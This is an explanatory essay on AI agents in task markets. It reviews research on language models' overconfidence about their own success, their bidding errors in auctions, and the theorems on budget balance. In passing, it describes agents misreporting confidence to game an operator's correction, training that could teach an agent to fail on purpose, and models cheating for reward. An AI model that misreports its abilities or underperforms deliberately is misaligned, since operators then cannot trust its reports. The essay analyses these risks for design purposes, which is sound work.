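Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, which the models attempted separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where both this ability and calibration appeared to be improving.

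A second experiment was more like a market. Each model was offered nine coding contracts in turn and could accept or decline each one, with its earlier attempts and results in view. Correct code earned $1 and wrong code cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, and used all 512 possible sequences of the two kinds, so half the contracts overall were too hard for the models. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

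GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and still earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. It was no better at telling which contracts it would succeed at, but it now declined those that looked least promising. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. Even after nine contracts, every model's average prediction was still above 50 per cent.

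The models' choices made sense given what they believed. Almost all of them fitted a simple rule, which was to accept a contract if the estimated chance of success exceeded a threshold. The threshold could depend on the profit so far, w. At the threshold p, a rational model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility u satisfies

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit or loss so far has a threshold of 0.7. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues found that every model was risk-averse at every level of profit. For most models, the aversion was roughly constant until they had lost more than $2, then weakened. The instructions probably contributed to this caution, since they told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident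 of completing.

Risk aversion partly offset overconfidence here when agents made decisions, but not when they stated probabilities. An operator might therefore learn more by offering an agent specific terms and seeing whether it accepts than by asking it to estimate its success rate.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 multi-step software repairs and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reason before they answer did no better than the others. Result-based payments give an agent a reason to abandon a hopeless job, but this benefit is weaker if the agent grows more confident as it fails, because it will carry on.

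*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors on 100 harder software tasks. One agent did the work, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some estimated before the work began, some after reviewing the finished code, and some after searching it for bugs.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after a review | Predicted after a search for bugs |
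|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini had the widest gap between predicted and actual success after a review, predicting 77 per cent and achieving 22 per cent. But agents bid before they start, so Gemini's earlier prediction of 99 per cent matters more to a market. Discrimination before the work was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. With so few tasks, none of these scores is clearly better than chance.

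### Tests of newer models

Overconfidence depends heavily on the difficulty of the work. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to predict their success on 93 easier software repairs. The models completed between 75 and 81 per cent of them, but their average predictions ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, which had overestimated itself by 37 points on the harder tasks, underestimated itself by 4 points on these, and GPT-5.2 underestimated itself by 17. In a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also found the most overconfidence on hard tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. Some of the underconfidence in MarketBench may instead have arisen because the prompt didn't mention that the models could run tests and revise their code.

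Later models sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate their own performance. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success at command-line tasks by 13 points on one test set and 15 on another. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to score programs they had just finished. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

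The largest recent error comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after checks, it predicted a success rate of 61.7 per cent and achieved 10.3 per cent. Letting the model choose probably widened this gap, because a model that picks the problems it is most confident about will also pick many that it has misjudged. Its predictions still helped distinguish the conjectures it settled from those it did not, with a discrimination of 0.71. It settled 24 per cent of the conjectures to which it gave a probability of 0.75 or more, and 7 per cent of the rest.

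These tests overturn the finding that every model is overconfident but support the finding that models rank tasks better than they estimate probabilities. None of them repeats the paid contracts, so they don't show whether newer models learn faster from failure.

An agent's report may contain no private information at all. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour, including sycophancy and cheating for reward. Leading models predicted this behaviour no less accurately when the question didn't refer to them, and their answers fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Their predictions seem to reflect how AI systems behave in general rather than how they differ from one another. If the same is true of success at tasks, an operator could learn as much by asking any good model about B as by asking B. B's owner may still have more information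 than either model, from test results that nobody else has seen.

### Corrections by the operator

An operator with records of past jobs can correct the reports. If A has succeeded in half the jobs for which it reported 0.9, the operator can read its next report of 0.9 as 0.5 and give the job to B. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) does this in an auction that assigns steps of a problem to different models. It uses past results on similar tasks to convert each model's stated confidence into an estimated success rate, then chooses the model with the best balance of success and cost.

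On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, Agora scored 71.9 per cent with two models to choose from, while the better model alone scored 68.1. On scientific programming, Agora scored 44.4 per cent and the better model alone scored 44.2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small size of the second gain to Agora's use of a correction fitted on competition programming, a different kind of work.

Rescaling an agent's predictions can fix their calibration without improving discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues cut the average calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions from 0.42 to 0.01 by rescaling them. But the original predictions barely distinguished successes from failures, so the rescaled ones must lie mostly near the average success rate of 35 per cent. They would help an operator compare this agent with others, but would not help the operator decide which jobs suit it.

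Agora pays nobody, so its models have no reason to change their reports to counter the correction, but in a market they would. Suppose the operator finds that, across all agents, a report of 0.9 usually corresponds to a true value of 0.7, and a report of 0.95 to 0.85. If B and C report honestly, B's corrected surplus is 40 and C's is 45, so C gets the job. If the operator corrects 0.97 to 0.9, B does better to report 0.97. Honest reporting is then no longer optimal, and as agents adjust their reports, the records used for the correction become outdated.

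Correcting each agent's reports using its own record is fairer to B, but A will still try to avoid the correction. A believes that its success probability is 0.9 and that the operator is wrong to read its report as 0.5, so it has a reason to report 0.99, for which the operator may have no record. The owner also has to consider how today's report will affect tomorrow's correction, which the proof of honesty for a single job does not cover.

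The operator can avoid these problems by giving the record to the agent instead of adjusting its report. Under result-based payments, the agent gains from using the information, and honesty remains its best strategy. Fradkin and Krishnan tried this by adding a short summary of each model's past predictions, successes and costs to its prompt. Average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but the models' average profit in simulated auctions hardly changed because they still couldn't tell which particular tasks they would fail.

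*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of their ability and of the effort a task requires predicted success better than their stated confidence. However, a VCG payment rule needs a probability. The operator would have to use past results to convert the ratings into probabilities, and agents could then change their ratings in response.

### Training with scoring rules

A *scoring rule* rewards a forecast according to the stated probability and what then happens. The rule is *proper* if stating one's true belief gives the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other statement gives a lower one. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. If an agent states probability q, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

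score = 1 − (q − Y)²

If the true probability is p, the average score is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. If the true probability is 0.5, A scores an average of 0.75 by stating 0.5 and 0.59 by stating 0.9. The simpler score 1 − |q − Y| is not proper, because an agent that believed the probability was 0.6 would do best to state 1.

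Paying A by its Brier score on one job wouldn't help, since A would still state the 0.9 it believes. Training can help because it applies the score to many tasks and reinforces the statements that score better. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way on simulated household tasks. At each step, the model stated the probability that it would complete the task. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. From its first step, the trained model could recognise tasks it was likely to fail, which is the important ability for bidding because an agent bids before it starts work. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

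The details of the reward matter. An agent that always fails and always predicts failure gets a perfect Brier score, so training on the score alone could teach an agent to fail on purpose. Hathidara rewarded success as well. One version of the training also added 0.1 × 4q(1 − q) to keep the model from stating only 0 or 1. That makes the rule improper, because the average reward is now highest at

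q = (p + 0.2)/1.4

A model that succeeds nine times in ten would learn to report a success probability of about 0.79. If B had this training and C did not, B's apparent surplus would be 49 and C would get B's job.

Hathidara's experiments used only older models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a leading model would gain from such training. If it worked, owners would have a good reason to pay for it, since A's mistake costs its owner 30 tokens a job.

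### Whether losses drive out overconfident agents

A's owner would soon notice losses of this size and retrain A or withdraw it. Smaller errors can last much longer. Suppose another agent has B's cost of 30 and a true success probability of 0.85, but believes the probability is 0.95. It reports a surplus of 65, beats B and loses 5 tokens a job on average. Its profit is 100 tokens higher when it succeeds than when it fails, so the average loss is hard to detect at first. The owner would need about 200 jobs to be reasonably sure that the agent was losing money, and by then it would have lost about 1,000 tokens.

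Agents can also lose money when their errors average out to zero. Suppose ten agents are all as good as B, but each is equally likely to estimate its success probability at 0.85 or 0.95. At least two will almost certainly estimate 0.95. One of them wins, another sets H at 65, and the winner loses 5 tokens on average. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. An agent that knew how unreliable its estimate was would move it towards 0.9 before bidding, but few agents seem to know this.

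Overconfident agents do not always lose money. In MarketBench's simulated auctions, each model bid alone against a random reserve price between $0 and $1. If it bid below the reserve, it got the job, received the reserve price for success and paid $2 for failure. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both completed 80.6 per cent of the tasks, so each should have bid about 48 cents, leaving aside computing costs. Gemini overestimated its success rate, and its average prediction implied a break-even bid of 15 cents. GPT-5.2 underestimated its own rate, which implied a bid of $1.16. Gemini won 85 per cent of its auctions and earned 30 cents a task, more than any other model, while GPT-5.2 won 5 per cent and earned less than a cent a task.

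Gemini profited because the reserve price was often well above its break-even point. Winning too often would have cost it more against strong rivals. Losses therefore remove overconfident agents mainly where competition is close. Underconfident agents may disappear first because they rarely win work.

### Learning costs from comparisons

Agents misjudge both their abilities and the resources they will need. In MarketBench, Gemini predicted it would process about a thirtieth of the text it actually processed. In an early AgentTime study, GPT-5.5 expected software tasks to take 72 minutes on average, but they took 17.5.

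An agent that can't put a number on its cost may still be able to say which of two jobs it would rather do. As noted earlier, Landolt and colleagues estimate costs from such comparisons and apply VCG payments to the estimates. They assume that an agent's cost is a weighted sum of known features of the job, such as the number of pages and tables in a contract. They also assume that the agent chooses between two jobs with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry model:

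probability of preferring job x to job y = 1/(1 + e^(−(cost of y − cost of x)))

If two jobs cost the agent the same, it picks each half the time. If one costs 1 token less, the agent picks it about 73 per cent of the time. The operator can therefore infer costs from choices. Suppose B prefers a 10-page contract to a 12-page one in 73 per cent of its answers. Two extra pages must then cost it about 1 token, so a 60-page contract costs it about 30. Comparisons reveal only differences in cost, so the method also has to assume that doing nothing costs nothing.

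For each agent, the operator selects K comparisons that together reveal as much as possible about the weights, then finds the weights that make the agent's answers most likely.

With d features, the estimation error after K honest answers is roughly proportional to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. This error limits what an agent can gain by answering falsely, for the same reason as with inexact optimisation. An honest agent can lose by taking part, but by no more than this limit. The total cost of the chosen assignment may exceed the minimum by roughly that amount times the number of agents.

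Landolt and colleagues also give a version for repeated jobs, which alternates between asking questions and using the answers for longer and longer periods. An agent's possible gain from lying over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), so its average gain per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3). With 1,000 times as many rounds, the average gain is about a tenth as large.

To estimate B's costs from its choices, the operator must know how random those choices are. If B were twice as sensitive to cost as the operator assumed, it would choose a job that was 1 token cheaper 88 per cent of the time, and the operator would estimate the difference as 2 tokens. If B always chose the cheaper job, the operator could rank the jobs by cost but couldn't tell how much their costs differed. Language models may also choose an option because of its position in the prompt, as Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios.

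With comparisons, an agent doesn't have to state a number, but its answers must still reflect its true costs. GPT-5.5's forecasts in AgentTime hardly varied with how long the work took, so its comparisons might be no more accurate. An operator would do better to measure such an agent's costs on past jobs.

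## Whether language models bid honestly when honesty is optimal

An AI agent that is given its exact cost and told only to maximise profit may still misreport that cost by mistake, even when honesty is optimal. Several experiments isolate this mistake by telling a language model what an item is worth to it, asking it to earn as much as it can, and having it bid in an auction where honesty is a dominant strategy. Because the model is given its value and can't gain by lying, any gap between its bid and that value is a mistake. The highest bidder buys the item in these auctions, so bidding below value corresponds to overstating cost in a market for work.

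### Why honesty is hard to see in a sealed bid

Suppose A, B and C are certain to succeed, and A, with a cost of 20, is choosing between sealed bids of 20 and 35 under the second-price rule. Bidding 20 is the better choice, as shown earlier, but to see this A has to compare the two bids against every possible rival bid. If A compares only the worst result of bidding 20 with the best result of bidding 35, exaggerating looks much better, because A may lose and earn nothing with the honest bid but earns 70 with the exaggerated one if the next bid is 90.

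A clock auction, like the falling-price auction described earlier, makes this comparison unnecessary. At each step, A either stays or leaves for good. At a price of 60, A earns nothing if it leaves. If it stays and plans to leave at 20, it earns nothing at worst. Once the price falls below 20, A can only lose money by staying. A can therefore choose correctly at every step without thinking about B and C.

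Shengwu Li named this property *obvious strategy-proofness* in 2017. It requires that, at every point where a deviation would first depart from the honest strategy, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of deviating. The clock auction and the sealed auction are equivalent under the revelation principle, but they differ in how easily a bidder can find the honest strategy.

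### Sealed bids and clocks with older models

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested both formats with three bidders, each with a random value between 0 and 49 dollars. The clock price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders did not learn when others left. The researchers chose four older models that could follow the rules but still made mistakes.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
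|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid below their value on average but came closer to it in the clock auction. Some sealed bids missed by 10 to 20 dollars, and errors that large mostly disappeared with the clock. Claude's average understates its errors because its high and low bids partly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, its sealed bids missed by about 2 dollars on average.

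Obviousness may be only part of the reason for the improvement. A clock auction also keeps the current price in view and gives bidders a simpler question to answer. Zhu and colleagues cite research on human bidders in which seeing the clock and learning when others left both helped, while bidding step by step added no significant benefit. A clock auction also doesn't reveal how long the winner would have stayed, so some errors go unseen.

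People tend to make the opposite mistake and bid too high. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compares models with results from published laboratory experiments. In a 1993 experiment with second-price auctions, 67 per cent of human bids were above the bidder's value and only 6 per cent were below it. When GPT-4o missed its value, it bid too low 81 per cent of the time. Both people and GPT-4o bid more accurately in clock auctions, where the price rises and bidders drop out. In a related setting, the average human error fell from 9.3 per cent of the average honest bid to 3.5 per cent when bidders could see others leave, and to 5.8 per cent when they couldn't. GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7 per cent to less than 1 per cent in both kinds of clock auction.

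### Habits from first-price auctions

Zhu and colleagues had the models write a short plan before each bid. When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it, so the mistake was usually in the plan. The most common plan suited a first-price auction, where a bidder must bid below its value to profit. With a value of 34 dollars, GPT-4o wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid 33.90. Under the second-price rule, bidding below value only adds a risk of losing.

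GPT-4o used nearly the same strategy whatever the winner had to pay. The table compares its bids with the equilibrium bids for three bidders, using Shah and colleagues' formulas.

| The winner pays | Equilibrium bid ÷ value | GPT-4o's average bid ÷ value |
|---|---|---|
| Its own bid | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The second-highest bid | 1 | 0.88 |
| The third-highest bid | 2 | 0.88 |

The effect of this habit on a task market depends on how many agents share it. In a first-price contest among three agents with costs between 0 and 100, each agent should add a third of the difference between its cost and 100. If A, B and C did this under the second-price rule, they would bid 46.7, 53.3 and 60. A would still get the job, but the client would pay 53.3 tokens instead of 30. If only C bid honestly, it would win with its bid of 40, and the surplus would fall from 80 to 60.

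An operator that checks only whether the right agent wins can miss such errors. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two models, and the bidder with the highest value won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid its value in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, with winning bids between 75 and 100. In their example the three values are 40, 65 and 90, so the top bidder wins at a price of 65 whether it bids 75 or 90. Scout's winning bid was 90 every time, which suggests that the trials repeated the same values. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than honest bids in 30 different auctions would be.

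Small bidding errors also cost the bidder very little. Against two honest rivals with values spread evenly between 0 and 49 dollars, an honest bidder earns about 4 dollars per auction on average. Bidding 1 dollar below its value lowers that by about 1 cent. Training a model on auction profits would therefore penalize small errors only weakly.

### Better and worse explanations

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed format and changed only the explanation of the rules. The most helpful addition, which they call a payoff tree, described in words what happens if the bid wins and if it loses, and stated that the bid doesn't set the winner's payment.

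| Added to the rules | Average error in dollars, either direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.20 |
| A payoff tree | 1.29 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 1.95 |
| An instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | 3.07 |
| Questions about what the other bidders will do | 3.93 |
| An instruction to be risk-averse | 4.71 |

The two most helpful texts in the table state a useful fact about the auction. Asking the models to think about their rivals made them bid worse, since the best bid doesn't depend on rivals. Each of the two improvements is statistically significant on its own, but both fall just short of significance after a correction for all twenty texts the researchers tried.

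An agent's explanation is a poor guide to whether it has understood the rule, so an operator testing its instructions should check the bids. The worst-case instruction raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2 to 43 per cent without clearly improving the bids. The payoff tree improved the bids but hardly changed how often the plans mentioned the payment rule.

Short explanations also helped in a market without money. Zhu and colleagues had models act as students ranking four schools, under a matching rule that makes an honest ranking a dominant strategy. The older models put 4.2 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order. When the prompt explained that a rejection only sends the student to the next choice, the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. An operator could match agents to tasks in a similar way.

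Naming the auction may help too. In an earlier simulation (Yin, 2025, *InfoBid*), GPT-4o always bid exactly its value when it knew that value. The prompt called the model a rational bidder in a second-price auction, and the model's explanations repeated the textbook advice for that format. Zhu and colleagues' standard prompt explained who pays what but did not name the format. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the name may not fully explain GPT-4o's better result.

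### Newer models and a reworded rule

Zhu and colleagues ran the same sealed auction with four newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini. The models' average error under the standard wording was 3 cents, and both GPT-5 models bid exactly their value. Many of the plans included a correct argument for honesty. GPT-5 mini also bid accurately in Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions, where it should bid below its value. Its average error there was less than 0.1 per cent of the average equilibrium bid.

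Extra help with the standard wording can hardly improve the bids of models like these, but a change of wording can still make them much worse. One version of the prompt called the highest rival bid the "price to win" and explained that anyone who bids more wins and pays that price. The rule is the same, but economists developed this style of description to help people see why honesty is safe. With this wording, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.7 dollars and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.12 to 2.24, while both GPT-5 models still bid exactly honestly.

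Sonnet 5 had worked out the best bid for a first-price auction, two-thirds of the bidder's value when there are three bidders. Always using that formula would miss the honest bid by about 8.2 dollars on average, so Sonnet 5 probably used it in nearly every auction with the new wording. Against honest rivals, the formula costs a bidder 26 per cent of its expected profit. The new wording left out the phrase "second-highest bid", which may be how Sonnet 5 had recognised the auction. The older models did about equally badly with both wordings.

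Clock auctions do not remove this sensitivity to how the auction is described. Losing bidders built on Sonnet 5 dropped out at prices that differed from their values by an average of $0.49 under one description, about one step of the clock, and by $2.12 under another that described the bidders' values as related. Clock auctions also require a bidder to answer at each step. In Shah and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini did not complete a single one because it stated the correct strategy outright instead. An operator could have software carry out the stated strategy, but that would turn the clock auction back into a sealed-bid auction.

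An operator should therefore test its exact wording on every model it expects to take part, and test again when either changes. An owner can more simply have a short program submit the agent's estimated cost as its bid. The model then can't misplay the auction, although its estimate may still be wrong.

### Bidders that must work out their own value

These experiments are easier than a real task market. In the main tests, the researchers assigned each bidder its value, and the stakes were imaginary. The bidders competed for one item, did no work afterwards and never reported an ability. The near-perfect results of newer models therefore show that these models can find the honest strategy when they know their value, but not that they would report a cost or success rate accurately.

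Bidding gets worse when bidders are uncertain of their value. Yin told some GPT-4o bidders only whether their value was in the high or low group. Those in the high group tended to bid less than their own estimate of their value, and those in the low group tended to bid more. Telling them their group's average value reduced both errors.

Shah and colleagues also tested items that were worth the same to everyone, but each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of that worth and so had to allow for the winner's curse. GPT-5 mini's average error in second-price auctions was 15 per cent of the equilibrium bid, compared with 0.2 per cent when it knew its own value. The result comes from only 30 bids, but it matters for agents built on the same model because they may all misjudge the same difficult contract.

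### A clock for capability claims

The result-based payment also has a clock version. The operator gradually raises H, the amount it subtracts from the winner's payment. Each agent stays in while it would still accept the job on the current terms, which are 100 − H tokens for success and a fine of H for failure. With the original costs and success probabilities, A leaves at 30 and C at 55. B then gets the job with H at 55, the same terms it would get by reporting honestly.

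Whether honesty is obvious here depends on how we treat the risk of failure. When H is 40, B can leave and earn nothing. If it stays, it may win at 55, fail, and lose 85 tokens including its cost. If we count that loss as the worst result of honesty, honesty is not obvious. If B cares only about its average profit, a job is worth 60 − H to it, so it can't expect a loss from staying until H reaches 60, and honesty is obvious again.

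In that weaker sense, obviously strategy-proof designs do extend to capability payments for a single task. But B can calculate the figure of 60 only if it knows that it succeeds nine times in ten. With the clock, B doesn't have to think about A and C, but newer models already do that well. An agent that overestimates its success rate will still stay in the auction too long.

Any change to the payments that made honesty obvious in the strict sense would create another problem. B would have to recover its full cost even when it failed, since otherwise refusing the job would always be safer. But if agents never lost money by failing, A could claim that it was certain to succeed without any risk to itself.

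The approach also has limits with several tasks. In a chain of tasks, honesty under the result-based rule isn't even an ordinary dominant strategy. Zhu and colleagues note that matching without money can make honesty obviously dominant only for some priority orders.

### Guo's limit on errors

Guo, who recommends replacing VCG with obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, offers an upper limit on how often language models would depart from honesty in them:

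error rate ≤ ε₁ + T × σ²/δ²

Here ε₁ is the rate of ordinary mistakes, T is the number of decisions, σ measures how much prompts shift the agent's valuation, and δ is the smallest margin by which honesty beats a deviation. The resulting limits range from 0.127 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.220 for Mixtral 8x22B, and the limit for GPT-4 is 0.157.

These error rates come from the simple games mentioned earlier, so they aren't reliable limits for an auction and can't show whether an obvious design reduces mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of sealed-bid and clock auctions is much better evidence on that question.

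The formula also has two mathematical problems. First, the proof treats ε₁ as the chance of a mistake at each decision but doesn't multiply it by the number of decisions. GPT-4's ε₁ is 0.138, so if its mistakes were independent, it would have a 77 per cent chance of making at least one in ten decisions. Second, the margin δ is zero in an ordinary clock auction, because an agent that stays may still lose and earn nothing, just as it would by leaving. The second term then divides by zero, so the formula gives no limit for the best-known obviously strategy-proof auction.

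Guo's proposed mechanism wouldn't solve the capability problem either, because it takes each agent's success probability as known. It offers an agent a task at a price equal to the task's value times the best rival's success probability, divided by the agent's own. If a task is worth 100 tokens, an agent with a success probability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.85 would pay 94.4 tokens for an average return of 90, even before the cost of doing the work.

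## Deficits, overpayment and assumed distributions of types

Even if every agent bids honestly, someone has to fund the payments. VCG's guarantee of honesty for private values holds whatever the distribution of the participants' types, as Jehiel and Moldovanu note. It therefore doesn't require a *prior* (an assumed probability distribution of those types), although critics sometimes say it does. Priors become useful when the operator also wants to balance its budget or pay less.

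### Where a deficit comes from

So far the operator has usually known what a finished task is worth to the client. Now suppose that only the client knows it values a task at 100 tokens, and that the only available agent is certain to succeed at a cost of 30. VCG charges the client 30, the cost its presence imposes on others, and pays the agent 100, because the client would get nothing without the agent. The operator has to cover the 70-token deficit.

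That shortfall equals the entire surplus from the trade. Neither side can trade without the other, so each adds the full 70 tokens of surplus, and VCG payments give each a gain of that amount. The gains total 140 tokens but the trade creates only 70, so the operator has to fund the other 70.

Competition between agents reduces the deficit. In the original market, where B's surplus is 60 and C's is 55, the client adds 60 tokens to the total surplus and B adds 5. The client pays B's cost of 30 and B receives 35 on average, so the operator loses 5 tokens a job. If another agent were as good as B, the deficit would disappear. The charge of 30 also removes the client's reason to declare a value of 180 instead of 100, since the higher figure wouldn't change what it pays.

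If the operator knows the client's value, the client has nothing to misreport and can pay what the agent is due. In the original market, the client pays B 35 and keeps 55, but with a single agent it pays the full 100 and keeps nothing.

A client that runs the mechanism itself has the same problem. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) studies a retailer that plans deliveries jointly with a supplier. In its example, a new plan costs the retailer $30 more and saves the supplier $150. Under VCG the supplier pays $30 and keeps the whole gain of $120. The retailer can add a fixed fee of, say, $50 without giving the supplier a reason to lie, but a fee above $120 would make the supplier refuse the plan. Since the retailer can't see the supplier's savings, the paper suggests finding the right fee by experiment.

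### The Green-Laffont theorem

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that changing the payment formula can't generally remove the imbalance. If utility is quasi-linear and participants can value the options in any way, no mechanism can always choose the option with the highest total value, make honesty a dominant strategy and have payments that sum to zero for all types.

The theorem doesn't depend on participation being voluntary, so compelling owners to take part would not help. The operator also can't, in general, share a surplus among the participants without affecting their reports.

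A single trade shows why balance fails. Let W(v, c) be the surplus when the client's value is v and the agent's cost is c. Only Groves payments work here, and they give each side the other's reported value plus an amount that depends only on the other's report. The two payments therefore add up to

W(v, c) + (a term in v alone) + (a term in c alone)

This can always be zero only if W is the sum of one term that depends only on v and another that depends only on c. In that case, W(100, 30) + W(40, 60) would equal W(100, 60) + W(40, 30). But the first sum is 70 + 0 = 70 and the second is 40 + 10 = 50, so W can't be split this way.

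Balance is sometimes possible with more participants and a narrower range of preferences. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, consider people who choose an amount K of something they share, where each person values it at θK − K²/2 and θ is private. The total surplus contains products of two people's θs but never of three. In a group of three, each term therefore omits at least one person's θ, and the operator can account for the term in that person's payment. Three owners buying shared computing could balance their payments this way if their values had this form. Laffont and Maskin tried several other forms without success and conjectured that no other interesting one works.

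An operator can also balance the budget by ignoring one participant's preferences. Suppose the owners of agents A, B and C are choosing a test for judging work. The operator applies VCG to the owners of A and B and gives their payments to C's owner, whose preferences are disregarded. Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, call such a participant a *sink*. They prove that every truthful, exactly balanced mechanism needs a sink if it does not randomize and treats all options alike, even when values lie within known limits. The greatest possible loss per participant shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of participants n grows, so the method suits large groups better than small ones.

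### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) asked whether a weaker standard of honesty would allow a single trade to take place without an outside subsidy. They assume one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Both parties are risk neutral with quasi-linear utility, and each knows only its own value. The values are independent, each has positive probability density throughout an interval, and the intervals overlap.

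Under these assumptions, no mechanism can have all of the following properties:

- trade takes place whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, and never when it is lower;
- honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium;
- neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the trade provides a subsidy.

By the revelation principle, the result also covers every form of bargaining between the two.

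The impossibility depends on its assumptions. If the client's value is never below 60 and the agent's cost is never above 50, a fixed price of 55 satisfies all four conditions. Even when the ranges overlap, a fixed price can work if only a few types are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's own example, scaled up here, the cost is 10 or 40 and the value 0 or 30, and a price of 20 produces every worthwhile trade. But if the cost and the value are each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100, efficient trade still needs a subsidy. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can also be possible without quasi-linear utility. Dropping the assumption that participants predict each other correctly helps less, because *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the impossibility to a broad class of other theories of behaviour.

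Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. If the client's value and the agent's cost are both equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, this subsidy averages 16.7 tokens. That equals both the average surplus from efficient trade and the average loss under VCG, so the operator saves nothing in this case by settling for Bayesian honesty.

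### Trading without a subsidy

An operator with no outside money has to give up some worthwhile trades. One option is a *double auction*, in which the client and the agent each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the client's is higher. With the same uniform distributions, in one equilibrium the agent asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25, and the client bids two-thirds of its value plus 8.3. If the agent's cost is 30, it asks for 45. A client with a value of 100 bids 75, and they trade at 60. A client with a value of 50 bids only 41.7, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a surplus of 20.

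| Rule | When trade happens | Average surplus | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | value above cost | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Double auction | value at least 25 above cost | 14.1 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 50 | cost below 50, value above 50 | 12.5 | 0 |

No unsubsidised mechanism can beat the double auction's 14.1 for these distributions. But the bids depend on both sides knowing the distributions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also notes that the auction has infinitely many other equilibria, some of which produce no gains. With the fixed price, traders don't need to know the distributions.

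Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that for any two independent distributions, the best unsubsidised mechanism achieves at least half the surplus of efficient trade. For some distributions it can achieve no more than half. They describe these optimal mechanisms as complex and highly sensitive to the exact prior. They also cite Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson's theorem that only fixed prices, including prices drawn at random, combine dominant strategies, voluntary participation and exact balance.

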